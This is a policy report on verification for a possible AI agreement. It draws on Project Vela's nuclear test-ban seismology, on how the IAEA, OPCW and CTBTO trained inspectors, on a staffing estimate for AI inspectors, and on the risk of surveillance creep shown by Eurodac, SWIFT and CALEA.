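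## Funding verification research before a treaty: Project Vela and the nuclear test ban

Serial numbers and customs records mostly require good administration. Other parts of verification, such as working out from outside what a chip is computing, still need research, and a government has to decide whether to pay for it before anyone has agreed to a treaty. The United States faced a similar decision in 1959. It was negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, but scientists could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Project Vela, the research programme it set up, largely solved that problem, but countries did not agree on a treaty banning all tests until 1996.

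### The network that experts proposed in 1958

By the mid-1950s, fallout from nuclear tests in the atmosphere had created pressure for a ban. The American government wanted to settle how to check a ban before signing one, while the Soviet government wanted to stop testing first. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, recount that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev at first refused to send experts because he considered a ban a political question. He later agreed, and experts from both blocs met in Geneva in July and August 1958.

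The experts expected little trouble detecting explosions in the air or the sea. But they could detect a well-contained underground explosion only by its seismic waves, and they had recordings of just one, the American Rainier test of 1957. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT.

The size of the network depended on how small an explosion it had to identify. Soviet delegates proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. The experts thought this network would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. The remaining events, which Soviet experts put at 20 a year and American experts at 100, might need on-site inspection. The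 experts could not agree on who would decide when to inspect.

### The data that cast doubt on it

In October 1958 the United States finished the Hardtack II test series, which included several underground explosions. In January 1959, American negotiators told their Soviet counterparts that the Geneva network would reach 90% only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would look the same as five-kiloton explosions. According to Richards and Zavales, the true number was about zero.

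Scientists from the two sides met in late 1959 to examine the new data. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998), describes how they drew different conclusions from the same explosions. *M* is the seismic magnitude, a logarithmic measure of the size of the waves, and *Y* is the yield in kilotons:

- American scientists: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
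- Soviet scientists: *M* = 4.2 + (2/3) log *Y*

For a one-kiloton explosion, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet formula gives 4.2. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so the American scientists estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year would be at least as large as a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviet scientists estimated 3,000. At 20 kilotons the formulas almost agree, giving 4.95 and 5.07. The dispute was mainly about small explosions, which the Soviet scientists had left out of their calculation.

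The Americans also raised the possibility that a country could deliberately hide its tests. Physicists at RAND, an American research institute, had calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, enough to make a 300-kiloton explosion look like a one-kiloton explosion. Soviet scientists replied that a cavity would make no difference, or might even strengthen the signal. Their government asked why a country that was serious about a ban would spend money on ways to cheat.

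### The Berkner panel and the start of Vela

The White House science adviser asked a panel chaired by the physicist Lloyd Berkner how to improve the Geneva network without adding staffed posts. In its January report, the Panel on Seismic Improvement (1959) recommended larger groups of seismometers, unmanned stations 170 km apart in earthquake regions, instruments in deep holes, and the study of waves that travel along the Earth's surface. It also wanted existing stations around the world to get new instruments within a year, even if the United States had to supply them alone.

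The panel thought governments had neglected seismology compared with other sciences. The federal audit office, GAO, puts federal support for seismology in 1958 at about $500,000. In March 1959 the panel proposed about $18 million a year for research and better instruments, plus $12 million a year for two years of experimental explosions. Richards and Zavales say the government provided the money for seismology.

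On 2 September 1959 the Defense Department gave the work to its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now called DARPA). Project Vela had three parts:

- Vela Uniform dealt with underground explosions.
- Vela Sierra developed ground-based instruments to detect explosions high in the atmosphere and in space.
- Vela Hotel developed satellites for the same purpose.

Vela Uniform started with about $10 million in its first fiscal year and was spending at a rate of about $66 million a year in the next. That rate can't have lasted long, because the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts total spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million. Early plans included nuclear explosions for research, but officials postponed them because the two governments could not agree on safeguards against using the explosions to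 develop weapons.

The State Department's *Table Comparing FY 1964 Effort and Proposed Program for FY 1965* lists about $51 million for ARPA's research in fiscal year 1964, out of $101 million that the Defense Department devoted to monitoring. Most of the rest went to the Air Force to buy, build and run equipment. A government that budgets only for research may therefore underestimate the cost by half.

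### The seismograph network and the arrays

Before Vela, seismic stations used instruments with different frequencies and ranges, so their recordings were hard to compare. The historical study *Seismograph diplomacy* describes how this hampered the Geneva talks. Soviet delegates, for example, rejected the Hardtack II data because the Americans had not used the type of seismometer that the experts had specified in 1958.

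The World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network solved much of this problem. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey equipped about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States, with instruments that recorded continuously in a standard format. Six of these stations recorded the first Soviet underground test in October 1961. The network's earthquake records also helped establish the theory that the continents move on large plates.

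Vela also paid for arrays, which are groups of seismometers whose recordings analysts add together. Adding *n* recordings makes the signal *n* times larger, while random noise grows only by a factor of √*n*. If the noise at each instrument were independent, going from 10 seismometers to 100 would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The Berkner panel expected a factor of only 1.5 to 2.5, presumably because neighbouring instruments pick up some of the same noise. ARPA later built much bigger arrays, including one in Montana with 525 seismometers spread over about 200 km, and helped pay for NORSAR in Norway.

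### How to tell an explosion from an earthquake

Seismologists can identify many earthquakes by where they happen. Nobody can drill deep enough to explode a bomb 30 km down, so any seismic event below that depth must be natural. But depth estimates can be badly wrong when analysts do not know the local rock. In 1961 the United States exploded a bomb about 350 metres below New Mexico, and the seismic data put it at 130 km. The rules the Soviet Union had proposed would have classified it as an earthquake.

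The 1958 experts relied on first motion to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move upwards at every distant station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, and at some stations the ground first moves downwards. But background noise often hides the first movement, and a cheat who ran the station could reverse the recording by switching a few wires.

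A more reliable method compares body waves, which pass through the Earth's interior, with surface waves, which travel along its surface. An explosion produces much weaker surface waves than a shallow earthquake with body waves of the same size. Seismologists calculate a magnitude from each kind of wave, *m*b for body waves and *M*s for surface waves. An underground explosion in the Aleutian Islands had an *M*s of 3.9, while an earthquake with the same *m*b would have had an *M*s of about 6.1.

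In Nevada, surface waves from earthquakes averaged 0.8 magnitude units higher than those from explosions. The scale is logarithmic, so the earthquakes' waves were about 6.3 times (10^0.8) larger. Later work cited by Richards and Zavales found that location and depth were enough to identify 90% of events of magnitude 4.5 or above as earthquakes, and that comparing the waves could distinguish earthquakes from explosions in the remaining 10%.

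In 1959, the Berkner panel estimated that surface waves could identify at least a quarter of earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more. Researchers first published strong evidence for the method in 1963 and needed several more years to make it routine.

### Salmon and Sterling

American scientists tested the cavity theory with two explosions in a Mississippi salt dome. In October 1964 they set off Salmon, a 5.3-kiloton bomb packed tightly in the salt, which left a cavity about 34 metres across. In December 1966 they set off Sterling, a 0.38-kiloton bomb, inside the cavity. Its signal was about 70 times weaker than they would have expected from the same bomb packed in salt, so it looked like an explosion of roughly five tons.

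Both governments had been wrong. The effect was real, as the American physicists had claimed, but it was much smaller than the factor of 300 they had feared, though larger than the factor of ten that the Berkner panel thought likely.

The experiment did not show that a state could use the method in secret. The cavity was created by Salmon, a nuclear explosion that seismologists could easily detect. A state trying to cheat would have to dig a cavity unnoticed, and a bigger bomb needs a bigger cavity. Richards and Zavales conclude that the method is much less practical than people believed in 1963.

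### From a partial ban to a full one

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1958 | Formal negotiations begin in Geneva |
| September 1961 | The Soviet Union ends a pause in testing, and the United States follows |
| August 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water |
| October 1963 | The first pair of Vela satellites reaches orbit |
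| July 1974 | The United States and the Soviet Union agree to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons |
| 1976 | The Group of Scientific Experts starts work |
| 1984, 1991 and 1995 | The group starts its three international trials |
| September 1996 | The United Nations adopts the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty |

The 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests, and six countries went on to carry out more than 1,500 of them over three decades. The 1974 treaty reduced the size of these tests but not their number, as Ringdal (1987) notes.

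Even the 1974 limit was hard to check, because the same bomb produces stronger seismic waves in some places than in others. Richards and Zavales give later formulas for the two countries' main test sites:

- Nevada: *m*b = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*
- Eastern Kazakhstan: *m*b = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

A 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan would have a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst using the Nevada formula would estimate its yield at about 470 kilotons, more than three times the limit. A Soviet test that complied with the treaty could therefore look like a serious violation. The two governments renegotiated the treaty's verification from 1982 to 1990 and made joint measurements at each other's sites.

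The Group of Scientific Experts worked on a global monitoring system while governments still disagreed about a full ban. Experts from 30 countries and the World Meteorological Organization took part, according to a 1984 report by the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva. In the first trial, participants exchanged measurements from station recordings, and in the second they also exchanged the recordings. The third trial ran continuously and tested a prototype of the data centre that the treaty would need.

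Governments opened negotiations on a full ban in January 1994 and had a text in 1996. The end of the Cold War was surely the main reason they moved so quickly, but the negotiators also had a network design that many countries had helped to test. The final system has 170 seismic stations, about as many as the experts proposed in 1958. The treaty has still not entered into force because some countries have not ratified it, but a secretariat in Vienna already runs the network.

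### Whether the research came in time

Vela began almost a year after formal negotiations opened, so it shows what a well-funded effort can do once governments are already talking, rather than the effect of preparing long before they want an agreement. According to Richards and Zavales, seismologists could monitor underground tests by the late 1960s to the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. The work therefore took eight to ten years, while the diplomats had about four.

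Starting the research in 1954 might not have closed the whole gap, because nobody had yet carried out a contained underground nuclear test. Seismologists could have installed better instruments and studied quarry blasts, but to check their methods they needed recordings of nuclear tests, which were their main source of data and which governments wanted to ban.

The timing was better for the satellites. Sandia Lab News, published by the American weapons laboratory that worked on them, traces the programme to 1959, and the first pair reached orbit about a week after the 1963 treaty took effect. But the treaty did not depend on the satellites. The three governments banned tests in outer space even though an American panel had judged in 1962 that such tests would be difficult to detect.

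Politics also stood in the way of a full ban, so better seismology would have weakened only one of several objections. In 1961 the United States wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept three. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for eight to ten and Khrushchev was offering two or three. Research had helped to narrow the gap, because Vela scientists found that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, not 100. The Cuban Missile Crisis had also made both sides more willing to compromise. But the Soviet government still regarded inspections as a cover for spying, and President Kennedy would probably have struggled to get a full ban through the Senate.

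The test ban accounts for only part of seismology's progress. The National Academy of Sciences attributes some of the field's growth to oil exploration and the general expansion of science after the Second World War. But Barth credits the Defense Department with raising government funding for seismology more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s, an increase that no other user of seismology seems to have matched.

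### Technical doubt as a reason for delay

Some of those involved think that opponents of a ban used scientific uncertainty to delay it. In an interview for Columbia University's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts*, the seismologist Lynn Sykes recalls resistance to his work on detection, particularly from people at DARPA, which had funded much of the research. In *The politics of verification*, Van Der Vink and Paine (1993) conclude that the talks on the 1974 treaty showed how people can misuse technical arguments for political purposes.

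The timing supports this view. If doubts about detection had been the main obstacle, we would expect governments to have moved towards a full ban around 1970, but they waited another quarter of a century. Richards and Zavales also find that the advisers who briefed Congress often underestimated what seismologists could detect. Richards and Sykes are not neutral judges, though, since both worked at the Columbia observatory that did much of the early research on surface waves.

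The doubts raised in 1959 seem more sincere. Barth found that every scientist at the talks that year sided with his own government on the technical questions, but found no instructions telling the Americans to disagree. Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter of a test ban, helped present the cavity theory even though it damaged his cause. Scientists on both sides had very little data, and each group may have honestly interpreted it according to its fears.

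Both confidence in seismic monitoring and doubt about it could serve political interests. Bulgaria, a Soviet ally, later told the United Nations that national seismic stations were good enough to make international control unnecessary. The science largely supported this claim, but it also suited governments that did not want foreign inspectors.

Research alone can't settle such an argument, because deciding how much risk of undetected cheating to accept is a political choice. Governments could help by saying in advance what verification performance they would accept. Opponents could still change their minds when researchers reached the target, but they would have to do so openly.

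### What AI research funders can use

Several lessons from Vela apply to AI:

- Fund a field as well as a device. ARPA found that no single American institution had all the skills it needed, so it spread Vela Uniform over about 40 major contracts. AI verification needs chip designers, cryptographers and power engineers, who seldom work together.
- Give researchers common instruments and shared data. A public collection of power readings and network traffic from known AI workloads would let teams compare their methods on the same evidence.
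- Calibrate on the other side's equipment. Inspectors who learn what training looks like on Nvidia's chips could misjudge Huawei's, just as analysts who used the Nevada formula would have misjudged tests in Kazakhstan.
- Test the most worrying way to cheat. Until Sterling, estimates of the cavity effect ranged from nothing to a factor of 300. A rival may see such tests as preparation for cheating, which is a reason to invite it to take part.
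- Keep paying after the first success. ARPA's seismic budget fell from $31 million in 1970 to $9 million in 1975. About 15 years after the seismograph network began, the National Academies called its funding over the previous decade "marginal" and asked for at least $860,000 to keep it running properly. In the 1990s, according to the National Research Council, many leading seismologists stayed out of a government research programme whose budget was uncertain every year.

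The main difference is that a nuclear explosion sends a signal through the Earth whether or not the tester cooperates, so the United States could study Soviet tests from Norway or Montana. Heat and electricity use may help outsiders find an AI data centre, but most tools for checking what its chips are computing need the owner's cooperation. An AI verification programme that copied Vela and left questions of access to diplomats would therefore prepare much less of what a treaty needs than Vela did.

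AI verification will probably need continuing research even after governments have a working system. Seismologists could keep using what they learned in the 1960s about how waves travel through rock, but new chips and training methods may make a set of power readings obsolete within a few years. Developers can also deliberately disguise one kind of computing as another, whereas an earthquake resembles an explosion only by accident.

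AI researchers can produce test data more easily than the experts of 1958 could. Those experts had a single underground explosion to study, and each new one required a nuclear test. A laboratory with a few hundred chips can run thousands of permitted and forbidden workloads, record them all, and try to disguise one as the other. Only the largest training runs are too expensive to stage for research, so funders will need AI companies to let researchers take measurements during the companies' own runs.

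## Training inspectors and setting up a secretariat in advance

Measurements and chip registers are of limited use to an agreement unless inspectors have the right to enter data centres and know what to look for. Three international organisations have had to build a staff for this kind of work from nothing. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear plants, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and weapons stores, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) monitors the world for nuclear explosions.

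| Organisation | Starting point | Milestone | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Statute takes effect, July 1957 | First inspection, 1962 | About 5 years |
| IAEA | Statute takes effect, July 1957 | Standard agreement covering all of a state's nuclear material, 1971 | About 14 years |
| IAEA | Statute takes effect, July 1957 | Such agreements in force with Japan and much of Western Europe, 1977 | About 20 years |
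| OPCW | Preparatory Commission founded, January 1993 | Inspections due to begin, June 1997 | Nearly 4½ years |
| CTBTO | Secretariat starts work, March 1997 | 293 of 321 monitoring stations certified, end of 2025 | Nearly 29 years |

These intervals include long periods of political argument and waiting, so they overstate how long the practical work takes. But a future AI inspectorate would probably face similar arguments, and more staff would not end them sooner.

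### The IAEA's slow start

The states that founded the IAEA wanted it to check that nobody diverted civilian nuclear material to weapons, but they disagreed about how far those checks should go. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* recounts that in 1958 India, with Soviet support, proposed that the agency not set up an inspection division yet. The board rejected this by 17 votes to 6, and the agency appointed a Canadian physicist, Roger Smith, as the division's first member. Smith had no general rules to apply until January 1961. The board also spent 18 months discussing how inspectors should behave, and many governments were shocked at the idea of letting foreign officials into their most advanced laboratories.

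The first inspection, in 1962, checked the design of a small research reactor in Norway. Progress sped up greatly in 1963, when the Soviet Union unexpectedly started supporting inspections. By June 1970 the board had approved agreements with 32 states, and the inspection budget had risen from $354,000 in 1965 to nearly $1.3 million. The agency did not hold its first training course for inspectors until 1969, so lack of training was evidently not what had held it back.

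The agency was better prepared for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of virtually all their nuclear material. Before the treaty took effect in March 1970, officials drafted a standard agreement and rehearsed the negotiations with Finland. They sent a draft to member states six days after it did, and the board approved a final version a year later. Japan and the European Community still insisted on special terms, and their agreements did not take effect until 1977. Early drafting seems to have saved time with willing states, but much less with powerful ones.

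### Chemical inspectors trained before they were needed

States founded a Preparatory Commission for the OPCW on the day the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993. The convention would take effect 180 days after the 65th state ratified it, but not before January 1995. This guaranteed the commission six months' notice, and it planned its work around that. The commission's *Final Report* (1997) lists 123 authorised staff before the 65th ratification and 229 afterwards.

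That ratification came on 31 October 1996. The commission had already bought equipment, opened a laboratory and begun selecting candidates, so 148 trainee inspectors could start in early January. According to the OPCW's *Recruitment of Inspector Trainees for Training Group B* (1997), 32 trainees left the course before its final part to prepare for late-June inspections of American sites, about eight weeks after the convention took effect on 29 April 1997.

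The Arms Control Association reports that the first conference of member states approved more than 70 decisions, most of which the commission had already taken. The commission worked by consensus, so it left open the questions its members could not agree on.

These preparations cost 115.5 million Dutch guilders in core budgets plus 30.4 million for the final phase, or very roughly $80 million in total. Two weeks before the convention took effect, 97 states were late in paying a total of 11.3 million guilders for the final phase, more than a third of its budget.

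Early training also risked including people from countries that would not join the convention. Of the 146 people on the course in May 1997, 25 were citizens of states that had not ratified it. The OPCW initially appointed 110 inspectors and four assistants from the other 121. For the next course, it accepted only citizens of states that had joined before training began. An AI training programme could not use that rule before a treaty exists, but graduates whose countries stayed out could still be useful, for instance by advising their governments on whether to join.

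The OPCW is the most encouraging precedent, but its preparatory commission began work only after states had agreed on the text of a treaty, so it knew which chemicals, sites and activities inspectors would have to check. People preparing for an AI agreement do not yet know what inspectors will have to check. They can train inspectors in general skills but should leave detailed procedures until governments have chosen a rule.

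### A secretariat for a treaty that is not in force

The nuclear test ban treaty will take effect only when 44 named states ratify it. Nine of them have not, including the United States, Russia and China. The treaty's provisional secretariat nevertheless started work in Vienna in March 1997 and had 325 staff at the end of 2025, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). About two-thirds of the staff work on verification.

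The network already does much of what its designers intended. It detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and its stations traced radioactive material from the Fukushima accident in 2011. By the end of 2025, 22 states also had agreements to use its data for tsunami warnings, and 28 contracts gave researchers free access for work on subjects such as marine life and climate change. These benefits give governments a reason to fund the network even if they expect the treaty to remain out of force.

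The CTBTO's 2025 budget was $139.3 million, so ten years at that level would cost about $1.4 billion. The early equipment is also ageing, and during 2025 the secretariat worked on 62 projects to replace or renovate it. Members are paying less promptly. By the end of 2025 the CTBTO had collected 84% of the dollar contributions due, down from 95% a year earlier, and only 104 of its 187 member states had paid in full. Members also froze the 2026 budget in cash terms.

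The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows on-site inspections to settle disputed cases only after it takes effect, but the CTBTO is already preparing for them. It has 96 people in training and another 140 on a roster from earlier courses, and a division of only 33 staff runs the programme. Large exercises are harder to keep going. The last full field exercise took place in 2014, and after Sri Lanka withdrew as host of the next one, Namibia agreed to hold it in 2026.

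On balance, the monitoring network seems worth its cost because it produces useful information every day. Spending on inspections is more like an insurance premium. Most spending on AI verification would also be like insurance, since monitoring what chips are computing usually requires their owners' cooperation. This favours a small permanent staff and a trained reserve over a large organisation that waits for a treaty.

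### What AI security institutes can contribute

Some governments already employ people who test advanced AI. Britain founded the first national institute for this, now called the AI Security Institute, in 2023. The United States soon set up its own, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their staff look for dangerous abilities in AI models, sometimes before release, and study how well developers' safeguards work. An international network founded in November 2024 has run joint tests so that its members can compare their methods. It began with ten members, including the European Union but not China.

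These institutes could teach inspectors how to examine a model, and the British one has helped to demonstrate a way of analysing private data without exposing it. But testing a model a company supplies is different from checking what a data centre has been doing. The British and American institutes depend largely on voluntary agreements and have no general right to enter a data centre, count its chips, seal equipment or look for sites a company has not declared.

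The European Commission's AI Office has more authority. Under the EU AI Act, it can demand documents about general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. But these powers are for enforcing European product rules, and treaty inspectors would also need access to chips that never run a model for the European market.

Governments could give their institutes the missing powers, but this might damage the relationships with companies that the institutes' present work depends on. A company may show unreleased models to a technical partner more readily than to an inspector who can punish it. It would probably be better to give the powers to a separate body and have the institutes lend it specialists and training material.

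### The skills an inspector needs

An AI inspection needs at least four kinds of expertise:

| Skill | Work during an inspection | Where such people work now |
|---|---|---|
| Chip hardware | Identify chips, read serial numbers and spot altered circuit boards | Chip designers, server manufacturers, repair companies |
| Data-centre operations | Compare power, cooling and cabling with the declaration | Cloud companies, engineering contractors, national laboratories |
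| Machine learning | Judge whether code and records fit the declared work, and choose samples to repeat | AI companies, universities, AI security institutes |
| Evidence handling | Seal equipment, copy records and document who has held them | Forensic laboratories, auditors, existing international inspectorates |

Few people are expert in all four, so it makes sense to recruit specialists and teach each of them enough about the others' work to work as a team. The OPCW took this approach. It required junior industry inspectors to have at least six years of practical experience in chemical plants and senior ones at least ten, not counting time in sales, business management or government administration. It then taught them how to inspect in a course of about 20 weeks.

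Recruitment will be difficult because AI companies pay experienced engineers far more than international organisations usually can. In 1997, for example, the OPCW offered a senior inspector without dependants about $63,000 a year after tax. A secretariat could try to attract people late in their careers or offer short appointments, much like the three-year contracts OPCW members agreed on.

Borrowing staff from companies or governments would be cheaper but would make inspectors harder to trust. The IAEA's board insisted on full-time officials, perhaps for this reason. Even so, almost all of America's nuclear customers at first objected to having IAEA inspectors replace American ones, apparently because the new inspectors might come from hostile countries. An AI company would also worry that an inspector might later work for a competitor. Contracts could restrict such moves for a few years,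 but the secretariat would have to pay inspectors enough to accept the restriction.

A reserve roster avoids some of these difficulties. Its members keep their ordinary jobs and attend courses from time to time. The CTBTO makes its rostered inspectors pass two timed tests in each refresher cycle before they regain active status. Refresher courses for AI inspectors would have to cover new chips and model training methods as well as procedures. Members who work for AI companies could help train inspectors but should not inspect their employers' competitors.

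### Exercises at volunteer sites

Inspectors can practise before any treaty exists if someone offers them a suitable site. In 1962, the United States invited the IAEA to try its methods on four American reactors. In 1967, ten inspectors practised accounting for nuclear material at a reprocessing plant in New York State. They accounted for more than 99.7% of the material that passed through the plant, which gave the agency a baseline to improve on.

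An AI exercise could begin at a university computing centre or government laboratory, where the secrets are less valuable, and then move to a commercial data centre. It might work like this:

1. The operator declares its chips and recent work, and the organisers secretly add some errors, such as a missing rack of servers or a false training record.
2. A mixed team from several countries prepares from the declaration, visits the site and writes its report without help.
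3. Independent evaluators compare the report with the errors they know about. They also record false accusations, delays to the operator's work and any secrets that the team saw unnecessarily.
4. The inspectors and site staff change places and repeat the exercise with new errors, so that each side learns what the other needs.

The organisers should include people from rival countries, since each side is likely to think of tricks that the other has missed.

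### Model agreements and equipment

Volunteer sites are also a place to test inspection rules. The IAEA's 1961 rules gave a state at least a week's notice of an ordinary inspection. The state could reject individual inspectors, choose their entry routes, and send its own officials with them as long as this did not cause undue delay. It also had the right to see the results and dispute them before the board.

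Some of these rules would suit AI better than others. A week's notice might be acceptable for counting 100,000 installed chips, which an operator would struggle to move unnoticed. It would be too long for checking what the chips are doing, because an operator can stop a forbidden training run in minutes. A model agreement could therefore allow ordinary notice for an inventory but require immediate access to records or sensors. It should also specify whether inspectors may copy data, where they may analyse it and when they must destroy it.

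Signing such agreements site by site takes a long time. After nearly three decades, only 50 of the 89 states that host CTBTO monitoring facilities have signed an agreement or arrangement for them, and 42 of these are in force. The CTBTO operates many stations without an agreement, but having one makes it easier to import replacement parts without taxes or customs delays. AI inspectors would face a similar problem when carrying electronic equipment across borders, particularly if customs officers wanted to open or copy it.

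States can agree on an equipment list in advance. The Preparatory Commission for the OPCW approved technical requirements before buying about 15,000 items, and some member states helped to test the most important items. By April 1997, three-quarters of the equipment was in use for training, so inspectors learned on the tools they would take on inspections. An AI inspection team would need at least serial-number readers, cameras, tamper-evident seals, portable power meters and computers for examining records. Operators should be able to inspect this equipment before use, and it may be simplest to leave behind any computer that has held their data.

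### Finding a legal host

A secretariat has to be able to sign contracts, employ foreigners and protect its records from its host government. The Netherlands gave the OPCW's commission free use of an office building, with energy and maintenance included. The two sides also negotiated the legal immunities the commission's staff would need. They finished the draft agreement for the permanent organisation in January 1997, less than four months before the convention took effect.

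The test-ban treaty's founding documents, which are among the UN General Assembly texts on the subject, required its commission to plan the staff structure, estimate personnel needs, write employment rules, and recruit and train specialists. An AI group could start on most of these tasks with a few employees.

However, states are unlikely to give such a group the status of a full international organisation before they sign a treaty. An existing body could host it, or a willing country could establish it as a foundation under national law. States could also share the cost of a training centre. Harack and colleagues think agreements to pool resources for an international goal can already be verified, because members of a joint institution usually learn enough to see whether anyone is misusing the pooled resources.

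The choice of host country probably matters more for AI than it did for chemical weapons. A centre in the United States or China would give that country's intelligence services easier access to its staff and computers. A smaller country acceptable to both would be better, if it could protect the centre from both countries' intelligence services.

### How many inspectors an AI agreement might need

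The number of inspectors depends on how many sites they visit, how often, and how much work each visit involves:

**Inspectors = *S* × *V* × *I* × (*D* + *P*) / *W***

The example below uses invented figures for an agreement that covers large data centres:

- There are 200 declared sites (*S*).
- Inspectors visit each site four times a year (*V*).
- Each team has four inspectors, one for each kind of expertise (*I*).
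- A visit lasts three working days (*D*).
- Preparation, travel and reporting take another five days per inspector (*P*).
- Each inspector has 190 days a year for this work (*W*). This is 260 weekdays minus 30 days of leave, 10 public holidays and 30 days for training, illness and office duties.

The 800 visits would take 25,600 inspector-days, or a full year's work for about 135 inspectors. Adding 20% for surprise visits and possible undeclared sites raises the total to about 162 inspectors. That is less than half the number at the IAEA, which heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives as 350.

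A site with 100,000 chips has about 12,500 servers if each holds eight chips. The team could not examine them all in three days, so it would have to check a random sample. The table shows how the number of inspectors, including the 20% reserve, would change under other assumptions.

| Change to the example | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|
| None | 162 |
| Two inspectors also stay at each of the 20 largest sites every day | 254 |
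| Visits last ten days instead of three | 303 |
| Teams visit every month | 485 |
| There are 1,000 sites instead of 200 | 808 |

The number of sites is particularly uncertain because it depends on the rule's size threshold and on how far developers can spread training across small data centres. Remote monitoring could reduce the number of visits, but only if the parties trust the devices.

If the secretariat also employed one analyst for every two inspectors, it would need 81 analysts. The CTBTO has 107 administrative, legal and other employees for 218 who work on verification. The same ratio would add about 119 people, bringing the total, including inspectors, to 362. The CTBTO's budget is about $429,000 per employee, and at that rate the secretariat would cost about $155 million a year. This is only a rough guide, since the CTBTO's budget also pays for a worldwide network of stations,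 while AI specialists may demand higher salaries.

Some trainees would not become inspectors. The first OPCW course eventually produced 122 inspectors and four assistants (OPCW, 1998), about 85% of the 148 people who started. At that rate, an AI secretariat would have to train about 190 people to fill 162 posts.

Recruiting inspectors could take longer than teaching them. The OPCW advertised for its second course in May 1997 and planned to begin the 20-week training the following January, so it would take about a year to get from the advertisement to a qualified inspector. A government with two years of warning could therefore begin recruiting after it decided it wanted a limit, provided the course, equipment and inspection rules were ready or could be finished in the meantime. With only six months of warning, it would have to rely on people already trained, so a reserve roster would be most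 valuable in a sudden crisis.

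## Judging the risk of surveillance creep

A government that registers chips, trains inspectors and fits sensors to data centres before any treaty exists will have a working monitoring system but no agreed limits to verify. Critics fear surveillance creep, the use of a monitoring system for purposes beyond those for which people accepted it. Even if no treaty is agreed, later governments will inherit the system.

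### The objection at full strength

The objection applies even if the officials who build the system sincerely want it only for a treaty, because they can't choose their successors. A later government inherits the equipment, data and staff, and may not share the original reasons for having them. Building such a system from nothing would take that government years and a public argument about money, but turning an existing one to a new use may take only a new regulation or a quiet instruction.

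Such a government could misuse AI monitoring in several ways. A compute register would show which companies, universities and foreign customers hold the most chips. Records of what those chips ran could expose a company's research, or a model that the government dislikes. Officials could use devices that block work on chips to stop an opponent's computing altogether. As AI becomes more important, the case for a limit may grow stronger, but these powers also become more valuable to someone who wants to abuse them.

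Governments can misuse a monitoring system as soon as it works, but its main benefit comes only with a treaty, so the risk of misuse before then grows the longer the treaty takes. If the chance of misuse were 3% a year, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one misuse over ten years would be 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%.

Some preparations carry much less risk of surveillance creep than others. A trained inspector has no right to enter a building until a law grants one, and a prototype in a laboratory isn't used to monitor anyone. A register reveals more, and a device that can switch off chips in working data centres is the most dangerous. The risk of surveillance creep is therefore a strong reason to be careful about installing equipment, but a weak argument against research, training or drafting model agreements.

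### Four systems put to other uses

The European Union created Eurodac, a fingerprint database, to show which member state should handle an asylum claim. It opened in January 2003, and its founding regulation allowed officials to use the central records only for that purpose. The European Commission proposed police access in 2009, dropped the idea in 2010 and revived it in 2012. Peter Hustinx, then the EU's data protection supervisor, objected that having the data was not enough reason to use them for something else. The EU adopted the change anyway, and since July 2015 police forces and Europol have been able to search Eurodac when investigating terrorism and other serious crimes. They must check other databases first and may not run mass searches.

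Legislators changed Eurodac's purpose openly and lawfully, through the normal procedure. The existing records made the change easy, since Eurodac kept asylum seekers' fingerprints for up to ten years. The people affected had no vote. A further regulation, applicable from June 2026, adds facial images and lowers the minimum age for collection from 14 to six.

The American government needed no new law to obtain payment data from SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks. SWIFT had promised its members confidentiality, but it kept a copy of its traffic at a centre in Virginia. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used administrative subpoenas, which do not need a judge's approval, to demand data from that centre. The public learned of the programme from newspapers in June 2006.

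SWIFT did win some limits. The Treasury agreed to search the data only for links to terrorism, SWIFT's own staff could stop a search, and an outside firm, Booz Allen Hamilton, audited the programme. Civil liberties groups doubted the firm's independence because it did a lot of work for the American government.

Europe gained more influence over American access to SWIFT data when SWIFT stopped copying its European messages to Virginia at the end of 2009. In February 2010 the European Parliament rejected an interim agreement on access, and that July it accepted a revised one that required Europol to approve each American request. Europol approved them all, but in 2011 its own supervisory body found that the written requests were too general for Europol to judge properly, which made its review a weak safeguard.

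A surveillance requirement can also spread to new technologies, as one did in the United States. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires telephone carriers to build their networks so that police with legal authority can intercept calls. The FBI presented the law as a way to preserve its existing abilities as technology changed. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the requirement to broadband and many internet telephone services, and a federal court upheld the decision.

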